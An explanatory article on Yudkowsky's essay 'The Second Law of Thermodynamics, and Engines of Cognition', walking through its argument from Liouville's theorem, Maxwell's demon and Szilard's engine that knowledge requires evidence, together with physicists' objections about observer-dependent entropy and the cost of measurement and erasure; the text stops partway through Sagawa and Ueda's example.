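# "The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition": Yudkowsky's argument that accurate beliefs need physical evidence

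## The essay and its argument, step by step

*The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He argues that a mind cannot form accurate beliefs about something without physically interacting with it, and that forming them requires work in the physicist's sense, the kind an engine does. He bases this on the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that heat does not flow from cold things to hot ones by itself. A mind that knew the position and speed of every molecule in a glass of warm water, without having looked, could use that knowledge to turn the water into ice cubes and electricity. That would violate the second law, so no mind can get such knowledge without interacting with the water and doing work.

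Yudkowsky posted the essay on the group blog Overcoming Bias on 27 February 2008. Two sequels followed within two days, according to the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for the community blog LessWrong. All three belong to the Sequences, a series of posts he wrote between 2006 and 2009 that became the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* in 2015. Rob Bensinger's outline of the book lists this essay as number 186 of 333. His contents list for *Mere Reality*, the fourth of the book's six parts, places it in a group titled "Lawful Truth". LessWrong later used the title *The Engines of Cognition* for a separate work, a four-volume collection of over fifty of its community's essays from 2019.

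### Why energy is not enough

The essay opens with an inventor offering an assembly of wheels and gears that supposedly does work forever, because one spring winds up another as the first runs down. Nobody needs to inspect the machine to reject it, because every interaction between two particles conserves energy, and so any number of interactions does too. The assembly cannot create energy unless at least one wheel breaks the laws of physics, and the inventor has to show which one. Yudkowsky later makes the same demand of people who claim knowledge without evidence.

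Conservation of energy does not rule out every perpetual motion machine. It is easy to build a sealed box that turns ice cubes and stored electricity into warm water without changing the total energy. A box that did the reverse, turning warm water into ice cubes and electricity, would also conserve energy. Physicists call such a box a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, and the second law rules it out. Yudkowsky traces the second law to a theorem about possible states.

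The phase space of a system is the space of all its possible states, with a dimension for each particle's position along each axis and another for its momentum along that axis. Two particles need twelve dimensions. The state of the whole system at any moment is a single point in this space, and its history is the path of that point. If the exact state is unknown, the states the system might be in, given what is known, form a region. Each point in the region moves along its own path, so the region drifts and changes shape, but its volume never changes. This result is Liouville's theorem. It holds for any closed system with Hamiltonian dynamics, the standard form of classical mechanics, and quantum mechanics has an analogue of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* explains.

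Yudkowsky uses a simpler model with separate states that can be counted. Volume is then the number of states, and the theorem amounts to the rule that no two states ever merge into one. The requirement is stricter for continuous states. In a later LessWrong rerun of the essay, a reader asked why nobody could build a freezer that halves the velocity of every particle, since halving is one-to-one and destroys no information. But halving every momentum would shrink the region's volume, and other readers replied that the known laws of physics do not allow this without a compensating change elsewhere in the system.

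### The refrigerator and the process that cannot exist

Let X be a system with 8 possible states and Y a system with 4, so that the pair has 32 joint states. A law of physics for the pair is a rule that takes each joint state to a later one: X7Y2 might turn into X3Y3 after a minute. Suppose that X is certainly in state X1, while Y could be in any of its four states. Suppose also that the rule takes

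- X1Y1 to X2Y1
- X1Y2 to X4Y1
- X1Y3 to X6Y1
- X1Y4 to X8Y1

Yudkowsky writes that this is how a refrigerator works. Y begins spread over four states and ends in one, while X begins in one state and ends spread over four, so the number of joint states remains four.

Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution, H = −Σ p log2 p, and equals log2 n bits for n equally likely states. At the start, X has 0 bits and Y has 2. At the end, Y has 0 bits, and X has 2 for an observer who tracks exactly which four states are possible. Most observers will not do this. For an observer who notes only that X is between X2 and X8, X has seven possible states and an entropy of log2 7, or about 2.8 bits, so the total has risen from 2 bits to 2.8.

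Yudkowsky attributes the familiar growth of entropy to this imprecise tracking. The region of possible states keeps its volume, but it develops so many folds and tendrils that a simple boundary around it has to enclose a much larger volume than before.

The model also shows why a refrigerator needs surroundings that can become more disordered. Only eight of the 32 joint states include Y1, so a rule can guarantee that Y ends in Y1 only if there are at most eight possible starting states. X therefore has to start within a small range of states and spread into more as it takes on Y's disorder. It can't do this if it is already as disordered as it can be.

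His second example is a hypothetical process in which Y ends up in one state, as it did in the refrigerator, but X doesn't spread. The process takes X2Y1, X2Y2, X2Y3 and X2Y4 all to X2Y1, so the joint entropy drops from 2 bits to 0. Liouville's theorem rules this out because four states merge into one. If such a process existed, it would cool anything attached to it without increasing disorder elsewhere.

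Although the theorem has no exceptions, the second law is probabilistic. A particular glass of hot water could spontaneously turn into ice and electric current, because a minute fraction of the states it might be in lead to that outcome. The probability comes from ignorance of which state the water is in, so Yudkowsky calls the second law "Bayesian", after the approach that treats probability as a degree of belief to revise on evidence. In his view, the law strictly determines what one should believe about the water, even though it gives only probabilities for what the water will do.

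Heat also adds uncertainty, because the hotter the water, the wider the range of velocities any one molecule may have. Multiplying these uncertainties over all the molecules gives an enormous number, and the entropy is the logarithm of that number.

### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

So far the only way to squeeze Y has been to spread X. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that seems to do it without spreading anything. The demon, which first appeared in a letter of 1867, guards a small hole in a partition between two halves of a box of gas. The gas has the same temperature throughout, but its molecules move at different speeds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the demon lets through only slow molecules from the left and only fast ones from the right, so the left side grows hot and the right side cold. The hole's shutter moves without friction and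 molecules bounce off it without losing energy, so the demon does no work. An ordinary heat engine could then run on the temperature difference.

Replacing the demon with a simple mechanism does not help. In 1914 Marian Smoluchowski considered a trapdoor on a weak spring, which fast molecules push open from one side only. The collisions heat the spring until the door flaps at random. Its position then no longer depends on the arriving molecule, so it is as likely to be open at the wrong moment as at the right one. Smoluchowski left open whether an intelligent being might do better.

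Leo Szilard took up that question in *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System* (1929). He imagined a cylinder that contains a single molecule and sits in contact with a large reservoir of heat at temperature T. The operator slides a partition into the middle, which traps the molecule in one half, and notes which half it is. The operator then lets the partition move as a piston, and the molecule's repeated impacts push it toward the empty end of the cylinder, lifting a weight. When the piston reaches the end, the molecule has the whole volume again, and the operator removes the piston and starts over.

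The amount of work follows from the gas law for one molecule, in which pressure is kT/V and k is Boltzmann's constant. As the volume available to the molecule grows from V/2 to V, the work it does is the integral of kT/V over that range, which is kT ln 2. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The molecule does not slow down, because the reservoir replaces the energy the molecule gives to the piston. One bit of knowledge, the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, therefore makes it possible to turn at most kT ln 2 of heat at a single temperature into work.

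The rate of kT ln 2 of work per bit also holds for other amounts of information. If the partition goes in a quarter of the way along, the molecule is in the smaller part one time in four and then yields kT ln 4 of work. Otherwise it yields kT ln (4/3). The average is about 0.56 kT. The uncertainty about the molecule's position is about 0.81 bits, which corresponds to the same amount of work.

Szilard then removed everything mental from the operator's role. The operator only sets a lever, to the right if the molecule is in the upper half and to the left if it is in the lower, and the lever steers the piston. Szilard defined a measurement as this kind of coupling: the value of one quantity (the lever's position) comes to depend on the value of another (the molecule's height) at a given moment, then stays the same while the other goes on changing. While the piston moves, the molecule passes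 into the other half and the lever stays where it was. By the end, the engine has used up the correlation, so the lever's position no longer carries any information about where the molecule is.

### The demon that already knows

Yudkowsky's third example has the same structure. Suppose, he writes, that "Saint Laplace" reveals the exact position and velocity of every atom in a glass of water. (The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect that knew all such things.) Call the water Y and the demon who has received the revelation M, with four states each. M's state matches Y's, so the possible joint states are M1Y1, M2Y2, M3Y3 and M4Y4, and no others. The demon now acts on what it knows:

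- M1Y1 stays M1Y1
- M2Y2 goes to M2Y1
- M3Y3 goes to M3Y1
- M4Y4 goes to M4Y1

The water ends in Y1 whichever of the four states it started in, just as in the impossible process. But here M still differs from case to case, so no two joint states have merged. The process therefore doesn't violate Liouville's theorem.

Mutual information accounts for the difference. It measures how much knowing the state of one system reduces uncertainty about the other, and is defined as I(M;Y) = H(M) + H(Y) − H(M,Y). At the start, M and Y each have 2 bits of entropy, but together they have only four equally likely states, so their joint entropy is also 2 bits and their mutual information is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. Afterwards, M still has 2 bits of entropy, Y has none, and their mutual information is zero, so the joint entropy is still 2 bits.

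| Process | Entropy of X or M | Entropy of Y | Mutual information | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 0 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Impossible process | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Informed demon | 2 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 2 |

One can therefore remove 2 bits of entropy from Y either by moving them into another system or by using up 2 bits of mutual information. The demon cannot reset its own memory to a standard state at the same time, because a rule that took all four joint states to M1Y1 would be the same impossible process as before.

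Yudkowsky concludes that water whose state is fully known is cold in a real thermodynamic sense even before the demon touches it, a claim the next section examines. For his main argument he needs a weaker point. To know the state of Y is to have a brain or other memory whose physical state correlates with Y, and an engine can use that correlation to do work. He quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who called the adage "knowledge is power" a truth about thermodynamics as well as human relations.

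### The converse

If knowledge can stand in for fuel, it cannot be free. Yudkowsky states the consequence as a rule with two conditions. One system cannot gain mutual information with another without

- (a) interacting with it, and
- (b) doing thermodynamic work.

All the essay's claims about belief depend on this rule. Yudkowsky argues for it by reductio, saying that a system that gained mutual information in any other way could run a Maxwell's demon and break the second law.

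Suppose, for the reductio, that M in the four-state model acquires its 2 bits about the water without expending any work. It uses them as the informed demon did, to extract up to 2kT ln 2 of work. The water then warms up again from its surroundings, M acquires 2 fresh bits, and the cycle repeats. The only lasting results are that the surroundings have lost heat and a weight has risen. Lord Kelvin's version of the second law rules out any cycle with only those results, so at some point in the cycle M must expend at least as much work as its knowledge lets it extract. Szilard reasoned the same way in 1929 when he calculated how much entropy measurements must produce on average if the second law is to hold for his engine. For the engine with its partition in the middle, he got k log 2. Yudkowsky considers it a matter of words whether the demon must expend the work when it observes or when it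 erases its record to make room for the next observation.

Condition (a) also has a more direct justification. If M and Y start out independent and nothing connects them, what each does next depends only on itself, so they stay independent. M will not come any closer to matching Y, however intricate it is and however many internal states it passes through.

Yudkowsky sums up the argument in one sentence: "To form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it." Observation can happen through light, an instrument or another person's report, as long as a chain of cause and effect runs from the thing to the mind and makes the mind's state depend on the thing. Yudkowsky uses "evidence" to mean anything that correlates with its subject in this way. A mind that gathers and uses evidence is then a kind of engine, and like a car, it gives off waste heat to the extent that it is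 less than perfectly efficient. He makes an exception for the discovery of logical truths, which he grants does not count as negative entropy.

*Searching for Bayes-Structure*, the second of the two sequels, states the claim most forcefully. A mind starts with no mutual information with some part of its surroundings and later has 10 bits, enough to single out one possibility from 1,024. Yudkowsky argues that in between, the mind must have encountered evidence and updated on it at least partly as the rules of probability dictate. Otherwise it would have created mutual information from nothing and broken the second law. He compares a mind that reliably reaches the truth by a method that looks nothing like weighing evidence to a wheel that keeps spinning with no visible source of power. An observer should look for where the evidence gets in, just as a sensible person would look for a hidden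 battery in the wheel.

### The demon with blind faith

Yudkowsky then applies the argument to faith. If "blind faith actually worked as a method of investigation", one could build a Maxwell's demon that relied on blind faith to know the velocities of molecules, and it would turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes.

Szilard's engine makes it possible to calculate how such a demon would fare. Suppose the demon doesn't look, firmly believes the molecule is on the left, and lets the piston move right by a fraction d of the cylinder's length. Half the time it is right, and the molecule does work kT ln (1 + 2d). Half the time it is wrong and has to force the piston against the molecule, which yields kT ln (1 − 2d), a negative amount. The average is (kT/2) ln (1 − 4d²), which is negative for every d other than zero, however strongly the demon holds its belief. With d at a quarter, the demon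 loses about 0.14 kT per cycle. A demon without information therefore does best to leave the piston alone.

A mind without evidence might still guess correctly, and Yudkowsky considers this objection in *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, the first sequel. Someone proposes to guess the exact state of a pot of boiling water, and so put a hand in at a moment when it will not burn. Nobody can prove that the guess will fail. But the guess is even less likely to be right than the water is to cool the hand by chance, so a person who accepts the laws of probability has to expect a burn. Without evidence, the chance of guessing n bits correctly is 1 in 2^n, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits, and for a pot of water n is enormous.

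### The premises

In its strongest form the argument has eight steps.

1. The physics of a closed system never merges distinct states. A region of phase space keeps its volume.
2. Entropy in one system can therefore fall only if entropy rises elsewhere or mutual information gets used up. The second law is a corollary of Liouville's theorem.
3. The entropy in question is uncertainty about a system's state, and it is the same quantity that governs heat and work.
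4. An accurate belief is a physical correlation between a memory and the thing the belief is about, and mutual information measures it.
5. Mutual information is convertible into work, at up to kT ln 2 per bit.
6. A system that gained mutual information without interaction, or without doing work, could therefore break the second law. This gives conditions (a) and (b).
7. A mind can thus form accurate beliefs only by way of evidence, and it has to pay for them.
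8. The same holds for any subject and any method. A chain of reasoning in which no step brings in evidence cannot end in knowledge of something unobserved.

In step 8, Yudkowsky returns to the inventor with his wheels and gears, and closes by asking anyone with a long and clever argument about unseen things to name the specific step that breaks the laws of physics by supplying "true knowledge of the unseen". If no single step does, he sees no reason to believe that the whole argument can. In *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* he adds that each further detail that has to be true makes the whole argument less probable, just as each extra gear makes a machine less efficient. He writes that the extra details can hide the place where a tiny probability turned into a large one, as extra gears can keep the inventor from seeing why the machine should fail.

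## Does entropy measure what an observer knows?

Step 3 of the argument treats uncertainty about a system's state as the same quantity that governs heat and work. Yudkowsky took this view from Jaynes, who regarded statistical mechanics (the theory that explains heat by the motions of molecules) as a case of reasoning from incomplete information. Several of the essay's commenters objected to this view.

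### Two kinds of argon

A physicist describes a glass of water by a few quantities, such as its temperature, pressure and volume, which together define its macrostate. The exact position and momentum of every molecule make up its microstate, and an immense number of microstates fit any one macrostate. The entropy is k log W, where W is the phase-space volume those microstates fill. Jaynes (1992) points out in *The Gibbs Paradox* that entropy therefore belongs to a class of microstates and not to any one of them, and that experimenters choose the class when they choose what to measure. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. Experiments on its temperature and pressure yield one entropy function, while experiments on its temperature, strain and electric polarization yield another.

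To show that this has physical consequences, Jaynes imagines two kinds of argon, identical except that only one dissolves in "whifnium", an undiscovered element. One kind fills the left half of a vessel and the other fills the right half, at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the partition between them lets the gases mix. A physicist today would see argon mixing with argon, assign no change of entropy, and predict every available measurement correctly.

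Once whifnium is discovered, a physicist can insert a whifnium piston that lets one kind of argon through and blocks the other. The blocked kind pushes the piston as it expands to fill the vessel. A piston made of a second new element does the same for the other kind. Together the pistons deliver work equal to T times the entropy of mixing, which for n moles in equal halves is nR ln 2, where R is the gas constant. For one mole at room temperature, the work is about 1,700 joules, or kT ln 2 per atom, as much as Szilard's engine gets from its single molecule. An observer who has never heard of whifnium sees the argon start and finish at the same temperature and pressure while heat from the surroundings turns entirely into work, in apparent violation of the second law. An observer who knows about whifnium sees the argon gain exactly the entropy that the surroundings lose.

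So the work one can get out of a system depends on one's information about its microstate, which Jaynes calls "not a paradox, but a platitude". This is the reasoning behind the adage about knowledge and power that Yudkowsky quotes. But a physicist who had read about the two argons and owned no whifnium would get no work from them, because using the knowledge takes equipment. Jaynes acknowledges this when he says that the greater knowledge corresponds to a greater ability to control the process. In his 1965 paper, W measures both the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and the experimenter's control over it. Knowledge and control go together in ordinary laboratory work, but not in Yudkowsky's glass of water, where Saint Laplace gives the observer the position of every molecule but no pistons for extracting work.

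### Is the known water cold?

Yudkowsky's answer in the essay is an emphatic yes, setting quantum effects aside. A commenter asked whether a finger in the water would still get burned. Yudkowsky replied that it would only if it were put in at the wrong moment. Someone who knew every molecule's trajectory could wait until the molecules next to the finger all happened to be slow, though the wait would probably be longer than the time protons take to decay. The commenter objected that a thermometer left in the water would surely still read hot, and asked in what sense the water had become colder.

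Others in the thread defined temperature as the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Yudkowsky replied that the atoms of a fast-spinning iron flywheel have a great deal of kinetic energy, yet nobody calls it heat, because people know how to extract most of it as work and leave something colder behind. Another commenter proposed a metal shaft spinning so fast that its atoms have the same speeds as they would if the metal were a hot gas. An atom's position in the shaft determines its velocity, so nearly all the energy is available as work, whereas the gas has no such constraint and would yield hardly any.

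The flywheel shows that kinetic energy is not always heat, but it only weakly supports the claim about water, because its rate of spin is a macroscopic quantity that anyone can measure from outside. Even physicists who think entropy has nothing to do with knowledge would assign the flywheel low entropy. To distinguish the two views, one needs a system like the glass of water, which is ordinary in every macroscopic respect but known molecule by molecule.

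One commenter suggested counting the observer as part of the system. Under this proposal, the revelation doesn't change the water's own entropy but lowers the combined entropy of the water and the observer. If the observer walks away without using the knowledge, the water is unchanged.

The essay's arithmetic supports this. Before the informed demon acts, the mutual information lowers the joint entropy, but the water alone still has 2 bits of entropy. Its entropy is zero only given the state of the demon's memory, M. A thermometer is not correlated with M, so it responds to the water as it did before the revelation. "Cold" in Yudkowsky's sense therefore means that somebody with the right record could draw work from the water. Another commenter's phrase, "potentially colder", fits better and is strong enough for the argument about belief.

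### Boltzmann's entropy and Gibbs's

Yudkowsky went further in the comments, saying that entropy is a property of the observer, one so lawful that it looks like a property of the system. He was replying to a reader who pointed out that in the refrigerator example, two observers assign X different entropies if one tracks it more carefully, and who asked whether entropy wasn't supposed to be a property of the system.

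Ludwig Boltzmann's definition, the main rival, does make entropy a property of the system. In *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2015), Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues explain that one divides phase space into macrostates, and a system has the entropy of the macrostate that contains its actual microstate. People choose the division, but once they have chosen it, the entropy is a fact about the system. A revelation from Saint Laplace doesn't move the water into another macrostate, so the water's entropy doesn't change.

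The definition that Jaynes and Yudkowsky favour goes back to J. Willard Gibbs. It defines entropy as −k ∫ ρ log ρ, where ρ is a probability distribution over microstates. This is Shannon entropy in different units. Learning more about the system narrows the distribution and so lowers the entropy. Jaynes's 1965 paper attacks a different Boltzmann formula, which treats molecules individually and fails when they exert forces on one another. Jaynes accepts k log W and derives it from Gibbs's formula. Gibbs's formula and k log W agree for a system in equilibrium when nobody knows more than its macrostate, but they differ once somebody learns more.

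### Why Liouville's theorem is not enough

By Liouville's theorem, a region of possible states keeps the same volume as it evolves, so the uncertainty of an observer who follows it exactly never changes. Gibbs's entropy for a closed system therefore stays constant, even though total entropy should rise when gases mix or coffee cools. McGlynn (2025), in the *European Journal of Physics*, lists the theorem among the points in Gibbs's approach that still trouble students and teachers.

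The theorem also holds in both directions of time. A commenter on the essay imagined running the refrigerator backwards, so that X2Y1 goes to X1Y1, X4Y1 to X1Y2 and so on, and asked why the apparent entropy doesn't fall from 2.8 bits to 2. Another replied that an observer who knows only "X2 to X8" must also allow for X3, X5 and X7, which have to go to other states. That is correct, but the asymmetry comes entirely from how much the observer knows at the start, so something besides the theorem has to make entropy rise.

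For Boltzmann's entropy, the addition is the claim that the system, and ultimately the universe, began in a small macrostate. Since larger macrostates occupy vastly more of phase space, a system left to itself will almost certainly move into them. O'Connor, in *Jaynes on Entropy*, gives the chance of moving to a macrostate with less entropy as at most exp(−ΔS/k), where ΔS is the drop in entropy. For a heat engine at room temperature, the chance of getting a zeptojoule (10^-21 joules) more work than the second law allows could be as high as 79 per cent, while the chance of getting an extra microcalorie is below exp(−10^15).

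To explain why entropy increases, Yudkowsky adds that the observer tracks the possible states imprecisely. Jaynes had rejected this type of explanation in 1965. He argued that if entropy increases only because the distribution has been blurred, the increase is an artefact, since the blurred and sharp distributions predict the same readings for everything an experimenter measures.

Jaynes himself added an argument from reproducibility. Let a system start in equilibrium, and let W be the volume of the region containing all the microstates that fit its macrostate. During the experiment this region changes shape but keeps its volume. The experimenter's new readings are compatible with a region of volume W′, which includes microstates that this experiment could never have produced. If the experiment is to give the same readings every time, the evolved region must fit inside the new one. So W′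 is at least as large as W, and the entropy, k log W, has not fallen. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes (1989) compares this to pumping water from one tank into another, where a smaller tank can't hold all the water.

The argument is short and does not depend on the details of the molecules' motion. But the entropy rises only when the experimenter replaces the evolved region with the larger one, discarding what the starting conditions implied about the microstate. Sometimes that information matters, as in spin-echo experiments, where a sample with no net magnetization spontaneously develops a large one because of how it was treated earlier. Jaynes knew this, and restricted his version of the law to systems that start in complete thermal equilibrium.

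### Shalizi's backwards arrow

What happens if the observer throws nothing away? In 2004 Cosma Shalizi, in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, proved that entropy then runs in the wrong direction. He makes three assumptions:

- The dynamics are reversible, so no two microstates ever lead to the same later one.
- The observer updates by Bayes's rule, which raises the probability of microstates that made the latest observation likely and lowers the rest.
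- Thermodynamic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the observer's distribution over microstates.

Let S₀ be the initial entropy. Ordinary reversible dynamics evolve the distribution without changing its entropy. The observer then measures some macroscopic quantity M and updates. By an elementary inequality of information theory, the entropy of X given M is on average no greater than the entropy of X, with equality only if M and X are independent. The average entropy after the observation, ⟨S₁⟩, is therefore at most S₀, although a single noisy reading may leave the observer more uncertain than before. Shalizi's argument requires no assumption about chaos and holds whether or not the system is in equilibrium.

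Suppose a system Y has four states and moves each minute from Y1 to Y2, Y2 to Y3, Y3 to Y4, or Y4 back to Y1. An instrument shows only whether Y is in the lower pair (Y1 or Y2) or the upper pair (Y3 or Y4). The observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A reading of "lower" leaves Y1 and Y2 as possibilities, or 1 bit. A minute later those have become Y2 and Y3, and the next reading tells them apart. The two readings have reduced the entropy to zero without any cooling of the system.

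Since real entropy doesn't behave like this, at least one assumption must be wrong. Giving up reversible dynamics means rewriting basic physics, and the new dynamics would have to produce enough entropy to offset the reduction from whatever the observer learns. Otherwise, Shalizi remarks, observing a system closely enough would keep its entropy from rising.

Jaynes in effect gives up Bayesian updating. At each new reading, he picks the highest-entropy distribution that fits the current readings and ignores the earlier ones. Shalizi objects that this is incoherent in the technical sense, since someone who bets on such probabilities can be led into a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Applying the principle of maximum entropy to the old and new readings together doesn't help, because the resulting entropy is again no higher than at the start. Jaynes also takes account of history when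 he discusses spin echoes, so he cannot say that history never matters.

Shalizi would drop the third assumption. He argues that one can treat probabilities as degrees of belief and still hold that entropy is the logarithm of the phase-space volume compatible with the current macrostate.

A commenter put the paradox to Yudkowsky, who gave three replies. The first was that measurement takes work, or at least clearing the memory for the next measurement does, so the observer creates entropy while learning. The second was that real minds are not logically omniscient, and lose information because they lack the resources to follow every atom. The third was that in quantum mechanics the universe branches, which gives the observers in each branch new uncertainty.

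The reply about what measurement requires explains why the total entropy of system and observer doesn't fall, but the observed system's own entropy still does. If two flasks of gas were identical and only one was observed, the observed flask would have less entropy, although a thermometer would give the same reading for both. Another commenter, Douglas Knight, saw a tension between Yudkowsky's answer to Shalizi, which put the observer inside the system, and his claim that knowledge makes water cold, which used an ideal observer. Yudkowsky denied it, arguing that anyone who extracts work has to be inside the system. That answer makes sense if "cold" describes the water and observer together, but it doesn't support the claim that the water alone is colder.

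Shalizi had already answered the reply about limited minds in his paper. He grants that an agent short of time might sensibly ignore old data. But whether this gives good predictions depends on how thoroughly the dynamics mix the states, and Jaynes's approach was appealing because it avoided such questions. Relying on the agent's limits would also allow a new kind of Maxwell's demon, a purely passive observer who makes entropy fall for as long as the computation keeps up, and so for longer with a faster computer. It would still not explain why the entropy defined by heat and temperature should match the entropy in the agent's rough approximation. Since steam engines run no differently when better computers become available, this seems decisive against bounded minds as the source of the second law.

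Shalizi's proof concerns classical systems, so it does not cover quantum branching, and Yudkowsky may be right that branching supplies new uncertainty. But his essay sets quantum effects aside when it claims that water in a known state is cold, so they cannot support the classical version of that claim.

### A second law for observers who look

Bartolotta and colleagues keep Bayesian updating but change which quantity rises. Their system exchanges energy with surroundings that the experimenter cannot follow, so its behaviour looks partly random. At the end, the experimenter measures the system and revises the probability distributions for both its final and initial states, since the result is also evidence about where the system began.

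They then use the cross entropy, H(p,q) = −∫ p log q, in which p is the revised distribution and q the original one. It represents how much someone who had not seen the result would learn from being told the exact microstate, averaged using the probabilities of someone who had seen it. The Bayesian Second Law is that the change in this quantity, plus a generalized heat flow out of the system, is never negative.

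One of their simulations follows a particle on a spring in contact with a heat bath. It starts in thermal equilibrium, and after a short time the experimenter finds it at position 2, an unlikely distance from the centre when typical thermal fluctuations are about 1. In units where k is 1, these are the changes:

| Quantity | Start | End | Change | Change plus heat flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy before and after the measurement | 2.84 | 1.23 | −1.61 | −2.01 |
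| Cross entropy | 3.48 | 3.94 | +0.46 | +0.06 |

The heat flow is −0.40, so heat enters the particle from the bath. This result appears to violate the second law when measured with ordinary entropy, but it satisfies the new law by a small margin when measured with cross entropy.

Bartolotta and colleagues discuss Shalizi's result and accept that observation lowers an observer's entropy on average, but they expect the effect to be small in realistic systems, where ordinary entropy production is much larger. Their law does describe rare fluctuations from an observer's point of view, whereas Gibbs's entropy doesn't reflect them until someone makes an observation. But it doesn't restore the assumption that Shalizi wanted to drop. The cross entropy can be computed only after the result is known, and they warn against reading its rise as the growth of a dynamical quantity. For a closed system,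 the cross entropy stays constant, just as Gibbs's entropy does. They also leave the measuring device out of their analysis, so their result can't determine how much entropy the observer must produce to make the measurement.

### Which steps are at stake

Step 3 is disputed. Shalizi's proof gives a strong reason to reject its plain form, that thermodynamic entropy simply is an observer's uncertainty. Part of step 2 would then have to be rejected too. Liouville's theorem does forbid narrowing one system's range of possible states without widening another's or using up a correlation, but the second law does not follow from the theorem alone. It also requires a low-entropy past, Jaynes's condition of reproducibility, or some other added assumption.

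Step 5 is safer than it looks because the figure of kT ln 2 comes from the gas law and the position of a piston. Step 6 also doesn't need step 3 if it starts from Kelvin's version of the second law, which concerns only heat and work. Boltzmann's followers and Jaynes's both accept that this version holds, apart from rare fluctuations.

The counting of joint states in steps 1 and 4 doesn't depend on any definition of entropy. Two different joint states never become the same state, whether one calls the water hot or cold.

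## What does it cost to observe something?

Condition (b) of Yudkowsky's rule is that a system must do thermodynamic work to gain mutual information with another system. Counting joint states shows that this isn't quite right as stated.

### Copying onto a blank memory

Take the four-state water Y again, equally likely to be in any of its states, and a four-state memory M that certainly starts in M1, its blank state. A measurement could follow this rule:

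- M1Y1 stays M1Y1
- M1Y2 goes to M2Y2
- M1Y3 goes to M3Y3
- M1Y4 goes to M4Y4

The measurement takes four joint states to four others, which Liouville's theorem allows. The joint entropy is 2 bits before and after, while the mutual information rises from 0 to 2 bits. Counting states therefore gives no reason why the measurement must take work. But it does use up M's blank state, because M's own entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits.

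Now suppose nobody knows which state M starts in. All 16 joint states are possible, and a rule that always ended with M matching Y would have to map them to four, which is possible only if some other system takes on the missing 2 bits of entropy. If the surroundings take them as heat at temperature T, the process requires at least 2kT ln 2 of work.

A demon is in this position at the start of its second cycle, and clearing its memory takes at least as much work as the first cycle yielded.

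Clearing a memory takes less energy if it still matches what it recorded, because the copying can then be reversed. Charles Bennett, an IBM physicist, makes this point in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003). Adding x to a blank register y copies x into y, and subtracting x from y makes y blank again. Each operation exactly undoes the other, so neither requires a minimum amount of energy.

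A blank memory can also supply work. If the memory is a molecule known to be in the left half of a box, letting it expand into the whole box yields kT ln 2 of work, as in Szilard's engine. So condition (b) should instead require that a system that gains mutual information either do work or use up a blank memory that could have supplied that work. Yudkowsky came close to this in his reply to Shalizi's paradox, where he noted that even a device that never erases has to start in a prepared state and can't be used again.

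### Measurement or erasure?

Szilard attributed the demon's entropy production to measurement, but only by assuming the second law. The philosopher of physics R. E. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, calls this circular. In 1951, Léon Brillouin looked for an actual mechanism. His demon needs light to see the molecules, but the gas is already full of thermal radiation. A photon from the demon's torch needs a good deal of energy to stand out against that background, and producing and absorbing it creates more entropy than the demon can remove. This argument applies to observing by torchlight, so it doesn't show that every measurement must create that much entropy. John Norton (2026) points out in *Too Good to Be True* that Brillouin derived the entropy from the need to overcome thermal noise, without using information theory.

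Rolf Landauer, also of IBM, came to the question from computing in 1961. The laws of physics never merge two states, yet a computer seems to do so whenever it resets a bit, since both 0 and 1 become 0. The difference between the two must be preserved elsewhere, either in parts of the machine that carry no data or in the surroundings. Landauer's principle therefore holds that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work. Bennett applied this to the demon, arguing that it can observe Szilard's molecule without doing work, by copying the molecule's position onto a blank memory, but must do work to clear that memory.

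Bennett adds that the effect of erasure depends on what the memory holds. Erasing a random bit moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings, much as slowly compressing a gas does, and the process is reversible. If the bit's value already follows from what came before, the surroundings gain the same entropy but the memory loses none, so total entropy rises. A computer can avoid this increase by running a reversible version of its program that keeps a copy of the input.

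John Earman and Norton described a demon that seems to use what it knows to reset itself without dissipating heat. If its memory reads L, it runs a left-hand program, which extracts work and leaves the memory at L. If the memory reads R, it runs a right-hand program, whose last step turns the known R into an L. Each program is reversible by itself. Bennett replied that both programs end by returning to the same first instruction, where two different histories merge into one. The demon erases its bit at that point, even though neither program contains an instruction to erase.

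### Sagawa and Ueda's two boxes

Yudkowsky thought the choice between measurement and erasure was a matter of words. Seven months after his essay, in September 2008, the physicists Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda posted a result that goes a long way towards supporting him. In *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, they derive three bounds:

- work to measure ≥ ΔF − kT(H − I)
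- work to erase ≥ kTH − ΔF
- work to do both ≥ kTI

H is the Shannon entropy of the measurement's outcomes, and I is the mutual information between the memory and the measured system. Both are in natural units, in which one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69. ΔF is the average change in the memory's free energy, the energy it could deliver as work at a fixed temperature. It depends on the memory's design, so neither step has a fixed minimum of work on its own. The two together do, because ΔF drops out of the sum.

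Their example is a memory made of a partitioned box containing one molecule. The molecule is on the left for outcome 0 and on the right for outcome 1. The outcomes are equally likely, and the memory's standard state is 0.

When the two sides of the box are equal in size, erasure works as Landauer expected. The operator removes the partition, which takes no work, and then compresses the molecule into the left half, which takes kT ln 2. Measurement takes no net work. For outcome 0, nothing has to change. For outcome 1, the molecule expands from the left half into the whole box and the operator then compresses it into the right half, so the work from the expansion cancels the work of the compression.

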